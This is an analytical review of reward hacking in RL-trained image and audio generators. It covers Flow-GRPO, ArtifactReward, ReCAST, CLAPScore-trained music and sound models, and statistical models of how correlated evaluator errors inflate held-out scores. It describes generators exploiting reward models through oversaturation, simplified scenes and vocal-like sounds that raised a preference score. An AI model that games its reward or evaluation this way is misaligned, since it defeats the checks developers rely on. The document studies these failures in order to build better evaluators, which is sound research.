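On new prompts, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95% and its text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Quality scores on DrawBench stayed about level, and Liu and colleagues concluded that very little reward hacking had occurred, which they attribute to the KL penalty. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached the same reward as training without one and produced better images, which early stopping can't do. Gao and colleagues had found that in language models the penalty worked much like early stopping. The GRPO-Guard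 runs that lowered the gold score had no KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues set the penalty's strength by keeping the divergence small and nearly constant, which let them keep the quality scores held out. When they removed the penalty from the PickScore run, the quality scores did not fall, but the images lost their variety, a loss that scorers of single images can't detect.

The quality scores also can't confirm the gain on GenEval, since none of them counts objects reliably. The rise from 63% to 95% would be better tested by repeating GenEval with a different object detector, as Dinh and colleagues did when they replaced YOLOv3.

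DiffusionNFT raised a generator's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues give a starting score of 0.63 for the same generator. The lower figure arose because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, so much of the rise from 0.24 recovers what guidance would have provided. The guided generator is therefore the fairer baseline, including for held-out scores. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT quickly overtook the guided generator.

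### Four reward settings and eight scorers

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions, on three rewards and tracked eight scores during training. The rewards were HPSv2; GDino, which uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check for the requested objects; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth setting combined HPSv2 with GDino.

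These are the main changes for the smaller generator:

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score | GDino, ORM |
| GDino | GDino | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |

On the larger generator, training on GDino also raised ORM, but HPSv2, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA did not improve. Combining HPSv2 with GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The PickScore result is notable because training on PickScore raised HPSv2 in the DRaFT experiments.

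The HPSv2 runs went worst. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 for this reward because the scores began to collapse soon afterward.

Hong and colleagues describe the mismatch between scores as a direct manifestation of reward hacking. I think this is too strong, because a real trade-off could produce the same pattern. The images are better evidence of reward hacking. Training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated colors, and training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Under all four settings, the team also found structural artifacts such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

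### Scorers that miss distorted images

To find out why no reward had prevented the artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged only one to be free of artifacts. The table shows how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, with a tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
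|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score are clearly below chance. They tend to give the distorted image the higher score. UnifiedReward was right 78% of the time when it gave the two images different scores, but it tied on nearly half the pairs.

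The results weaken the earlier checks. Flow-GRPO measured quality with the Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and the first two would not have fallen even if the images had become distorted in this way. AR-GRPO used MANIQA as a reward. The pairs may not be typical of other generators' mistakes, but a stable Aesthetic Score is poor evidence that bodies and objects still have the right shape.

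ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It is a question-answering judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that answers whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers, the score is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The team didn't retrain the judge. They improved the question automatically, using about 200 labeled images:

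1. Start with a simple question about whether the image contains artifacts that look unrealistic.
2. Find labeled images on which the judge gives the wrong answer.
3. Have a language model reflect on these errors and write new versions of the question.
4. Keep the versions that give the labels the highest probability, and repeat.

The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction for the judge to ignore deliberate artistic styles. For one prompt, "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", HPSv2 scored the distorted image slightly higher than the clean one (0.336 to 0.329), while GDino and ORM each scored the two images equally. ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.75 and the distorted one 0.27. It is unclear whether the images used to tune the question overlap with the 202 pairs. If they do, the 80% is somewhat inflated.

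Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised GPT-4o's realism ratings in every setting. For the larger generator trained on HPSv2, the realism rating rose from 0.475 to 0.661, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582, probably because the colors became less vivid. These ratings come from models, so a study with human raters would still be useful.

It is less certain whether the original rewards made the artifacts worse. ArtifactReward scores did not rise meaningfully during training on the other rewards. On EvalAlign, a benchmark whose faithfulness score is sensitive to artifacts, the smaller generator scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training in the four settings. The rewards evidently failed to remove artifacts, but there is little sign in these figures that training on them added many.

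The result also depends on how good the generator was before training. Training on HPSv2 alone raised GPT-4o's realism rating for the smaller generator from 0.355 to 0.452, but lowered it for the larger one from 0.547 to 0.475.

### Thirteen wins of fifteen, and nine

In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore together, plus either text accuracy or GenEval. ReCAST gives each reward more weight at the denoising steps where it best distinguishes good images from average ones, without changing that reward's total weight. The usual approach keeps each reward's weight fixed throughout denoising.

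The team compared the two approaches under five sets of weights and three random seeds, for 15 matched pairs of runs. Four held-out evaluators scored the results. UnifiedReward-2 and HPSv3 are each built on a vision-language model.

| Held-out judge | Text setting: original, fixed weights, ReCAST | ReCAST's wins | GenEval setting: original, fixed weights, ReCAST | ReCAST's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
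| ImageReward | 1.140, 1.422, 1.482 | 13 of 15 | 1.024, 1.198, 1.289 | 9 of 15 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.388, 5.486, 5.578 | 12 of 15 | 5.949, 5.864, 5.968 | 10 of 15 |
| HPSv3 | 12.69, 12.74, 13.14 | 11 of 15 | 9.19, 8.02, 8.58 | 10 of 15 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | 3.015, 3.154, 3.176 | 11 of 15 | 2.682, 2.671, 2.705 | 9 of 15 |

ReCAST has the higher average in all eight comparisons, but the evidence is much stronger in some than in others. A sign test makes this clear. If the two approaches were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least w wins would be

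$$P = \frac{1}{2^{15}} \sum_{k=w}^{15} \binom{15}{k}$$

| Wins of 15 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 1.8% |
| 11 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 9 | 30% |

Luck alone would rarely produce thirteen wins, but it would produce nine or more in nearly a third of such experiments. The GenEval setting is therefore little evidence that ReCAST is better. The average ImageReward gain of 0.091 also comes mostly from one set of weights, where the fixed-weight runs varied widely and did badly on average. Without that set, the gain is about 0.02.

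The GenEval setting gives a cleaner comparison because the two approaches tied on the training rewards. In the text setting, ReCAST also scored higher on its training rewards, so some of its held-out gain may come from more effective optimization.

Even the 0.4% is too low, because the pairs aren't fully independent. For each seed, the runs for all five sets of weights resume from a shared warm-up stage, so a lucky warm-up can help all five pairs. If outcomes within a seed had a correlation of 0.3, the 15 pairs would count as about seven, and the chance of winning at least six of seven coin tosses is 6%. If outcomes within a seed were perfectly correlated, the experiment would have only three independent results, and the chance of winning all three would be 12.5%. The four judges' scores aren't independent confirmations either, since they score the same images.

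Some judges are less independent of the training rewards than others. The Aesthetic Score uses the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14, that supplied the CLIPScore reward. As a further check, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared images from the text setting on 1,000 prompts. It favored ReCAST in 57% of comparisons on average, and favored it under four of the five sets of weights.

The comparison with the original generator may matter more than the contest between the two approaches. In the GenEval setting, training with fixed weights raised CLIPScore from 0.240 to 0.299 and HPSv2 from 0.213 to 0.313. HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, fell from 9.19 to 8.02, and ReCAST recovered only about half of that loss. The training scores alone would have suggested an improvement in every respect. (The sizes of the rises are uncertain, since the original generator's GenEval score of 0.244 looks like the unguided figure in DiffusionNFT,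 although Chen and colleagues describe their evaluation as using guidance.)

### Different exploits from the same preferences

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used HPSv3 as a training target in *DiT-Reward*. Their own reward model, also called DiT-Reward, was trained on the same mixture of human choices as HPSv3, but it was built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rather than a vision-language model. The two predict human choices about equally well, with 77.6% accuracy for DiT-Reward and 76.9% for HPSv3 on the newest of four test sets.

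Yang and colleagues then used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against each reward model, with a KL penalty and otherwise matched settings. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated images generated from 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average overall rating across 18 checkpoints.

| Judge | Original generator | Trained on HPSv3 | Trained on DiT-Reward |
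|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

DiT-Reward led at every checkpoint under both judges, although HPSv3 kept a small advantage on prompt match late in training. The average for HPSv3 includes late checkpoints, so it doesn't show that training on HPSv3 never helped. In the DiT-Reward run, the target score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after both judges' ratings had peaked, the familiar pattern of overoptimization. Visible damage appeared around step 1,020 in both runs.

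The two generators degraded in different ways. The one trained on HPSv3 drifted toward strong saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colors and shapes. The one trained on DiT-Reward kept the overall structure better, but its colors could become muted, faces appeared where none belonged, and the images followed the prompts less closely. Since both reward models were trained on the same choices, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to their architectures and earlier training.

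A scorer trained on the same preferences as the target may therefore still detect some of its errors. For example, HPSv3 might penalize the stray faces produced by the generator trained on DiT-Reward, and DiT-Reward might penalize the garish colors produced by the generator trained on HPSv3. Scoring each generator with the other reward model would test this directly. Both reward models would probably miss some errors, because both generators also began to produce stiff, front-facing people and objects and to fill their images with invented detail.

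## CLAPScore as reward and metric in text-to-audio generation

Developers of sound and music generators raise CLAPScore with the same methods used to raise CLIPScore for images, from best-of-n selection to preference training, and then report it as an evaluation result. Their held-out checks are usually weaker than those for images, because audio has fewer scorers and many of them contain a CLAP model. Listening tests therefore matter more, but they often leave out the generator trained on CLAPScore.

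### Selecting clips by CLAP or by production quality

*SCORE* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied search at generation time to EzAudio, a diffusion-based text-to-audio generator, using 944 captioned recordings from AudioCaps, a collection of everyday sounds. The two rewards were CLAPScore and production quality, which Meta's Audiobox-Aesthetics model predicts from the sound alone.

To measure text match without depending on CLAP, they also adapted VQAScore to sound, using Audio Flamingo 3, a language model that accepts audio, as the judge. They called the result AQAScore. The table gives averages over three runs. Fréchet distance is the audio counterpart of FID, so lower is better.

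| Method | Reward | CLAPScore | AQAScore (%) | Production quality | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 0.65 | 90.05 | 5.73 | 18.87 |
| Best-of-n | CLAPScore | 0.72 | 91.57 | 5.81 | 15.75 |
| Best-of-n | Production quality | 0.67 | 89.49 | 6.32 | 17.74 |
| Best-of-n | Both, equal weights | 0.71 | 91.43 | 6.21 | 17.24 |
| EvoSearch | Both, equal weights | 0.72 | 91.63 | 6.34 | 15.75 |
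| EvoSearch | Both, 75% CLAPScore | 0.74 | 92.35 | 6.09 | 15.16 |

Selecting by CLAPScore raised that score by 10.8% but raised production quality by only 1.4%. Jung and colleagues see this as over-reliance on a single reward, or "verifier hacking". I don't think these figures support that, because a clip can match its caption better without sounding cleaner. AQAScore and Fréchet distance, which weren't used for selection, both improved. The improvement in Fréchet distance is clear, but the AQAScore gain is less than two standard errors.

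With selection by production quality, CLAPScore rose slightly while AQAScore fell, which Jung and colleagues again take as evidence of verifier hacking. But neither score was the target in that run, so this is a discrepancy between two held-out evaluators of text match. The discrepancy may also be noise, because with three runs each, the fall in AQAScore is about 1.5 standard errors and the rise in CLAPScore is less than one.

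Their remedy is a composite reward. CLAPScores differ by tenths and production quality by whole points, so a plain sum would mostly follow production quality. They therefore standardize each score first, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ on the training set:

$$\text{reward} = \alpha \, \frac{s_{\text{CLAP}} - \mu_{\text{CLAP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLAP}}} + (1-\alpha) \, \frac{s_{\text{PQ}} - \mu_{\text{PQ}}}{\sigma_{\text{PQ}}}$$

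Suppose clip A has a CLAPScore of 0.70 and a production quality of 5.8, and clip B has 0.60 and 6.3. A plain sum favors B, 6.9 to 6.5. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for CLAPScore and 1 for production quality, A is one standard deviation ahead on CLAPScore and half a standard deviation behind on production quality, so equal weights on the standardized scores favor A.

The composite helped most with EvoSearch, which scores half-finished clips, copies the best ones with small random changes and continues from there. Equal weights raised CLAPScore by 10.8% and production quality by 10.6%, but neither could serve as a check because both were targets. With 75% of the weight on CLAPScore, AQAScore rose by 2.3 points, about five standard errors, which is the best evidence in the study that the text match improved. Jung and colleagues report no listening test.

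### Five generators trained on CLAP or a similar model

Selection doesn't change the generator, but other teams have trained generators on CLAP's judgments. *TangoFlux* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) and *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both used forms of DPO, which trains a generator on pairs of better and worse outputs. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 rewards, including CLAPScore, on one music generator.

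*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for a music-generation challenge. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) applied reinforcement learning to Google's MusicLM. Its text reward came from MuLan, a model that matches music with text much as CLAP does. The other four used LAION-CLAP, an open family of checkpoints.

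| Generator | Target for text match | Model behind the metric | Score before and after | Did listeners compare it with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL | MuLan | The same | 0.58 → 0.71 | Yes, for a version also trained on audio quality |
| TangoFlux | 630k-audioset-best | 630k-audioset-fusion-best | 0.431 → 0.480 | No, only with other systems |
| DRAGON | LAION-CLAP's music checkpoint | The same | 0.300 → 0.317 | Not for the CLAPScore version |
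| MR-FlowDPO (400 million parameters) | music_audioset_epoch_15_esc_90.14 | The same | 0.33 → 0.37 | Yes |
| 2026 challenge entry | LAION-CLAP similarity, plus a preference ranker | music_audioset_epoch_15_esc_90.14 | 0.230 → 0.285 | The challenge's three metrics are automatic |

### TangoFlux and its sibling checkpoint

TangoFlux learns from its own outputs in five rounds, each with the same steps:

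1. Draw 20,000 captions at random from a pool of 45,000.
2. Generate five clips for each caption.
3. Score the clips with CLAP, and take the highest as the winner and the lowest as the loser.
4. Train on the 20,000 pairs.

Hung and colleagues deliberately used a different CLAP checkpoint for the metric than for the reward. Judging by their names, though, the two checkpoints seem to have been trained on the same collections, so this resembles testing one of OpenAI's CLIP models with another. The other metrics are more independent. After training, the audio tagger PaSST assigned more similar labels to the generated clips and the real recordings (divergence fell from 1.22 to 1.15), and Fréchet distance also improved.

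The listening test used 50 new prompts, and at least four people rated each clip. The table compares Elo scores for relevance to the prompt with CLAPScores on AudioCaps.

| System | CLAPScore | Listeners' Elo, relevance |
|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 0.480 | 1,628 |
| Tango 2 | 0.447 | 1,507 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.419 | 1,196 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.291 | 1,268 |

CLAPScore ranked the top two models in the same order as listeners did, but it scored AudioLDM 2 far above Stable Audio Open, which listeners slightly preferred. The two evaluations used different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Listeners did not hear TangoFlux from before its preference training, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the training on CLAP contributed.

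Hung and colleagues also compared CLAP-ranked pairs with BATON, a dataset of human labels. After one round of training, CLAPScore was 0.453 with the CLAP-ranked pairs and 0.437 with BATON. One would expect pairs ranked by CLAP to do better on CLAPScore, whichever data people would prefer. The CLAP-ranked pairs also did slightly better on the tagger's divergence, where lower is better, with 1.18 against 1.20.

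In another experiment, Hung and colleagues reused the first round's pairs instead of generating new ones. CLAPScore peaked in the second round and then fell, and the tagger's divergence rose. By the fifth round both were worse than after the first. With fresh pairs, CLAPScore rose until the fourth round. They suggest overoptimization as the cause of the decline, which is plausible, but they plot only one CLAPScore, so we can't tell whether the target checkpoint's score kept rising as the results got worse.

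The DPO loss itself offers another explanation. Let $e_w$ and $e_l$ be the generator's prediction errors on the winner and the loser, and let "ref" mark the errors before the round began. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \big[(e_l - e_l^{\text{ref}}) - (e_w - e_w^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. If the winner's error rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and the loser's from 1.0 to 1.3, the loss falls, although the generator has become worse at producing the winner. Hung and colleagues found that both errors did rise in every round. They therefore added the winner's ordinary training loss, which slowed the rise and gave higher CLAPScores. Ziv and colleagues tried the same addition on music and found no benefit to CLAPScore (0.37 with it, 0.38 without).

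### When CLAPScore fell and listeners heard an improvement

MR-FlowDPO uses three rewards: CLAPScore, production quality from Audiobox-Aesthetics, and a musical consistency score from HuBERT, a speech model that Ziv and colleagues retrained on music. They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 captions and kept only pairs in which one clip beat the other on all three rewards, by a wide margin on at least one. They also put target values for the rewards into the prompt, such as "Text alignment is 0.26", and asked for exceptionally high values at generation time.

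On test music similar to the training data, CLAPScore rose from 0.33 to 0.37 for the smaller generator and from 0.35 to 0.37 for the billion-parameter version. On MusicCaps, a public benchmark, the score fell slightly for both. Ziv and colleagues had professional annotators compare 100 pairs of clips from MusicCaps prompts, with five annotators per pair. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

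| MR-FlowDPO version | Compared with | Difference in CLAPScore | Listeners' net win rate, text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | Its original generator | −0.01 | +24 ± 12 |
| 400 million | MelodyFlow | −0.01 | +15 ± 11 |
| 400 million | AudioLDM 2 | −0.02 | +13 ± 10 |
| 400 million | MusicGen | −0.01 | −3 ± 10 |
| 1 billion | MelodyFlow, its original generator | −0.02 | +2 ± 9 |

CLAPScore was lower for MR-FlowDPO in all five comparisons, but listeners clearly preferred how well its audio matched the text in three and heard no clear difference in the other two. Fréchet audio distance was even more misleading. It rose from 2.70 to 6.47 for the smaller generator, which normally means much worse audio, yet listeners preferred the new version on quality and overall.

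The choice of prompts may explain part of the conflict. Ziv and colleagues computed CLAPScore on all 5,500 MusicCaps clips but removed prompts that mentioned vocals or poor sound from the listening test. A generator trained for clean, professional sound will do badly on a caption that asks for a muffled recording, so CLAPScore may reflect real failures that the listeners never heard. The differences in CLAPScore are also small, and the paper rounds the scores to two decimals.

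CLAPScore can miss problems with rhythm. Training a version on CLAPScore alone raised its score from 0.33 to 0.38, the highest of the versions in that comparison, but made its rhythm less steady. Ziv and colleagues estimated the tempo in each 3.33-second stretch of a clip and took the standard deviation, which rose from 7.77 to 8.40 beats per minute. In the version trained on all three rewards, the standard deviation fell to 6.00. The listening test did not include the version trained on CLAPScore alone.

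### DRAGON's second evaluator

DRAGON generates two clips for each prompt during training and moves the generator toward the one with the higher reward. With CLAPScore as the reward, the trained generator beat the original on CLAPScore for 60.1% of 2,185 prompts and on a predicted aesthetics score for 68.7%. The aesthetics result looks like strong held-out evidence of improvement.

But the aesthetics predictor uses a CLAP audio encoder, so a flaw in that encoder could raise both scores. Bai and colleagues fitted the predictor to 2,301 human ratings using kernel regression, which predicts a clip's rating from the ratings of clips with similar embeddings. A better check is to measure distances between each generated song and a collection of real music, using an encoder unrelated to CLAP. These distances improved for 61% to 65% of the prompts. However, that encoder is part of the music generator,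 so it isn't fully independent either.

Bai and colleagues ran a listening test on two other versions of the generator, one trained on the aesthetics predictor and one on the distance to real music. Twenty-one listeners compared five-second excerpts from each version with excerpts from the original.

| Training target | Win rate, aesthetics predictor | Win rate, listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics predictor | 85.2% | 60.2% |
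| Distance to real music | 78.3% | 61.0% |

Overoptimization explains only part of the gap between 85.2% and 60.2%. Listeners are inconsistent, which pulls their win rates toward 50%, and the gap is also wide for the version that never trained on the predictor. But the predictor favored the version trained on it by seven points, while listeners showed no such preference. Bai and colleagues also attribute this to overfitting.

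### Vocal-like sounds in instrumental music

The 2026 challenge entry raised CLAPScore from 0.230 to 0.285 on 100 test prompts, but only part of this gain can come from optimizing CLAP. Other researchers had trained the generator that scored 0.230. Kim and colleagues trained a new one with the same basic design, adding a preference score as an input, and it scored 0.262. They then generated about 630 clips, kept the top 64 by a blend of CLAP similarity and the preference score, and continued training with those clips added, which raised CLAPScore to 0.290.

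The score had slipped to 0.283 when the team changed how the generator used the preference score, and a final round of TangoFlux-style training on CLAP-ranked pairs raised it only to 0.285. Rerunning the finished generator with another random seed gave 0.300, a larger change than the final round made. The team had also used the same 100 prompts to choose generation settings.

The preference score comes from TuneJury, a ranker trained on about 22,000 human comparisons of music. In an early version, Kim and colleagues scored full recordings, including vocals, although the generator was supposed to make instrumental music. TuneJury's scores partly tracked whether vocals were present, and the generator learned to add vocal-like sounds that raised its reward.

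The team noticed because this generator's distance to a collection of instrumental music was 0.515, much worse than the 0.337 of an otherwise identical generator trained with scores for the instrumental part alone. Even the final generator sometimes produced traces of vocals, which the team removed with three passes of source-separation software. The distance metric uses CLAP embeddings, as TuneJury does, but comparison with instrumental music still made the unwanted vocals conspicuous. A check that shares an encoder can evidently still be useful when the reference data are well chosen.

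### The human comparison in MusicRL

Cideron and colleagues trained MusicLM to maximize its MuLan score, its predicted audio quality, or both. Training for the MuLan score alone raised that score from 0.58 to 0.71 and predicted quality from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Training for both gave the same MuLan score and a predicted quality of 4.4. Of the three trained versions, the team played only the one trained for both, MusicRL-R, to listeners.

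Experienced listeners compared clips for 101 prompts, with three people per pair. They preferred MusicRL-R in 65% of comparisons, preferred the original model in 13% and had no preference in 22%, so MusicRL-R's win rate was 83% excluding ties. Using a text–music model's score and a quality score together as rewards can therefore bring a large, real improvement. The test can't separate the contributions of the two rewards, and listeners rated text match, quality and appeal together.

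Cideron and colleagues then trained another version, MusicRL-U, with a reward model fitted to 300,000 choices by users of a public MusicLM demo. Its MuLan score fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, but listeners preferred it to the original 74% of the time. MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U both had an average rating of 3.54 out of 5, even though their MuLan scores differed by 0.16, more than the entire gain from training on MuLan. MusicRL-U also had the lower predicted quality, so listeners probably valued something that neither score measures.

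The users' own choices support this. In 15,000 pairs set aside for testing, users chose the clip with the higher MuLan score 51.6% of the time, a tiny but statistically detectable advantage over chance. Predicted quality matched their choices 53.3% of the time, and the reward model trained on users' choices reached 60%. Users had no instructions, so many may have picked the clip they enjoyed more. The result is therefore better evidence of how well MuLan predicts preference than of how accurately it measures text match.

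Cideron and colleagues also saw overoptimization by comparing rewards. After 10,000 steps of training on quality alone, the user-preference score began to fall. Training too long on user preference made the MuLan score fall sharply.

### How closely CLAPScore follows listeners

*Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) directly compared CLAPScore with listeners' ratings of how well a clip matches its caption. It used 2,405 caption-clip pairs from the RELATE dataset, rated from 0 to 10. The clips include real recordings and the output of four generators. CLAPScore's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.280 using LAION-CLAP and 0.278 using a separate CLAP model from Microsoft.

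They then fine-tuned LAION-CLAP on 1,925 rated pairs. The best version combined two losses. One penalized the difference between the cosine and the listeners' rating (rescaled to between 0 and 1). The other was CLAP's usual contrastive loss, with more weight on pairs that listeners had rated highly.

| Clips | LAION-CLAP | Human-CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.280 | 0.457 |
| Real recordings | 0.201 | 0.358 |
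| AudioLDM | 0.288 | 0.589 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.332 | 0.538 |
| Tango | 0.178 | 0.425 |
| Tango 2 | 0.144 | 0.310 |

Human-CLAP improves the correlations for every source, but its training and test ratings came from the same project, so it may do less well on new generators. Correlations are lowest for Tango 2, the only one of the four generators trained on CLAP-based preferences. This could be because the training exploited CLAP, or because Tango 2's clips are more uniformly good and smaller differences are harder to rank. The gap between Tango and Tango 2 under LAION-CLAP is too small to show which explanation is right.

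A different kind of evaluator agrees more closely with listeners' judgments. SCORE and *AQAScore*, which come from different groups, propose nearly identical metrics under the same name, but *AQAScore* tests its version much more thoroughly. That version inserts the whole caption into one question, which asks whether the audio contains the sound events the text describes. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

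AQAScore uses a probability from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and its rank correlation with the RELATE listeners was 0.556. When the same model wrote down a rating instead, the correlation fell to 0.397.

The table compares two language models with five CLAP checkpoints. PAM is another set of human ratings. The third column shows how often each scorer picked the clip that listeners had rated clearly higher. The last column shows how often each scorer chose the right caption when the options differed in the order of events, such as a dog barking before or after an engine starts. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

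| Scorer | RELATE, rank correlation | PAM, rank correlation | RELATE pairs (%) | Order of events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQAScore, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.556 | 0.589 | 77.6 | 67.0 |
| AQAScore, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.508 | 0.538 | 73.6 | 51.0 |
| CLAP, 630k-best | 0.432 | 0.477 | 71.0 | 21.5 |
| CLAP, 630k with AudioSet | 0.420 | 0.377 | 75.2 | 19.5 |
| CLAP, music with AudioSet | 0.364 | 0.436 | 76.0 | 14.8 |
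| CLAP, music, speech and AudioSet | 0.355 | 0.434 | 69.8 | 15.3 |
| CLAP, music and speech | 0.351 | 0.454 | 71.0 | 17.5 |

Both language models beat every CLAP checkpoint on the two sets of ratings, and they beat them by a very wide margin on the order of events. Replacing one CLAP checkpoint with another would therefore do little to reveal a generator that produces the right sounds in the wrong order. The advantage almost disappears on pairs with a clear winner, where Audio Flamingo 3, the model used in SCORE, is behind two of the checkpoints. These clips came from generators that had not trained on AQAScore, so the results don't show how reliable it would be as a training target.

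The CLAP correlations for RELATE are higher here than in *Human-CLAP*. Takano and colleagues excluded listeners who gave high ratings to deliberately mismatched pairs, and they may have used a different checkpoint. A CLAPScore correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the checkpoint and the criteria for excluding listeners.

The type of audio matters even more. "Audiobox", Meta's 2023 paper on a speech and sound generator, reports a correlation of only 0.028 between an existing CLAP model's scores and listeners' ratings. The correlation was 0.727 for Joint-CLAP, which Meta trained on descriptions of speech as well as sound.

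### Why a weak evaluator can mislead in both directions

Suppose that a held-out evaluator's score depends on the real text match q and on everything else that affects it, e. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated, an evaluator with a correlation of ρ with the real match gives

$$s' = \rho \, q + \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \, e$$

Training can change the average of e as well as the average of q, for example by making every clip louder or cleaner. The table shows how the scores of a weak and a strong evaluator change, in standard deviations.

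| Real change in text match | Change in everything else | Score change, ρ = 0.28 | Score change, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +0.28 | +0.90 |
| +1 | −0.3 | −0.01 | +0.77 |
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.29 | +0.13 |

With the weak evaluator, a modest change in style can hide a large real improvement or make one appear where there was none, so neither a flat score nor a rising one shows whether the gain on the target was real. Testing more clips won't help, because the shift in e affects the average too.

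Low correlations on individual clips are less harmful if the errors are random, because random errors cancel out over a large test set. That may be why CLAPScore could identify the best two systems in the TangoFlux comparison. The danger is errors that differ systematically between the original and the trained generator, which optimization tends to produce.

### Why audio has fewer independent evaluators

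Much less human data is available for training audio scorers than image scorers. The image scorers PickScore and ImageReward were each trained on well over 100,000 examples. Human-CLAP had fewer than 2,000 rated clips for training, and TuneJury pooled four open datasets to get 22,000 comparisons. MusicRL is an exception, with 300,000 human choices that Google could collect because it had a public demo. *AQAScore* lists the shortage of rated audio as a limitation of its own tests.

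Listening is also slow. A person can compare two images in a few seconds, but hearing two 30-second clips takes a minute because they have to be played one at a time.

Developers reuse CLAP at several stages. In the 2026 challenge entry, CLAP features help condition the generator, CLAP similarity helps select its training clips, and TuneJury takes CLAP embeddings as input. Two of the challenge's three metrics also depend on CLAP, so a single blind spot in CLAP could affect every stage from training to evaluation. The third metric comes from an audio language model, the same kind of model that AQAScore uses.

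Such models are probably the best automatic check now available of how well audio matches its text prompt, though their value for music is less certain. *AQAScore* proposes using its score as a reward for training generators, and anyone who does this will need a different evaluator for the results.

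## How independent a second evaluator is

Developers of text-to-audio systems use CLAP at nearly every stage, and CLIP is almost as common in work on images. A held-out scorer can therefore still make many of the same mistakes as the training target. A held-out score is more useful when the two scorers' errors are less correlated.

### A model of correlated errors

Let an image's target score be s = q + e and its held-out score s′ = q + f, where q is true quality and e and f are the scorers' errors. All three are normally distributed with variance 1. Quality is independent of both errors, and the errors have a correlation of ρ with each other. As in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, selecting images whose target score is 2 points above average raises quality by 1 point. The held-out score rises by

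$$\Delta s' = 2 \times \frac{\text{Cov}(s', s)}{\text{Var}(s)} = 1 + \rho$$

If the held-out evaluator's error is uncorrelated with the target's (ρ = 0), its score rises by 1 point, the same as quality. With ρ = 0.5, it rises by 1.5 points, which is less inflated than the target's score but still overstates the real gain by half. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation doesn't help, because their average also rises by 1.5 points.

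A developer can't work out ρ from the scores alone. With ρ = 0.5, the two scores have a correlation of 0.75 on ordinary images. They would have the same variances and correlation if quality had a variance of 1.5 and the errors were independent, each with a variance of 0.5. Selection would still raise the target by 2 and the held-out score by 1.5, but quality would then rise by the full 1.5.

Human ratings can separate the two cases. If the images that one scorer overrates, compared with people, are mostly the ones that the other overrates, the errors are correlated. (Mistakes by the raters will make the scorers look a little more alike than they are.)

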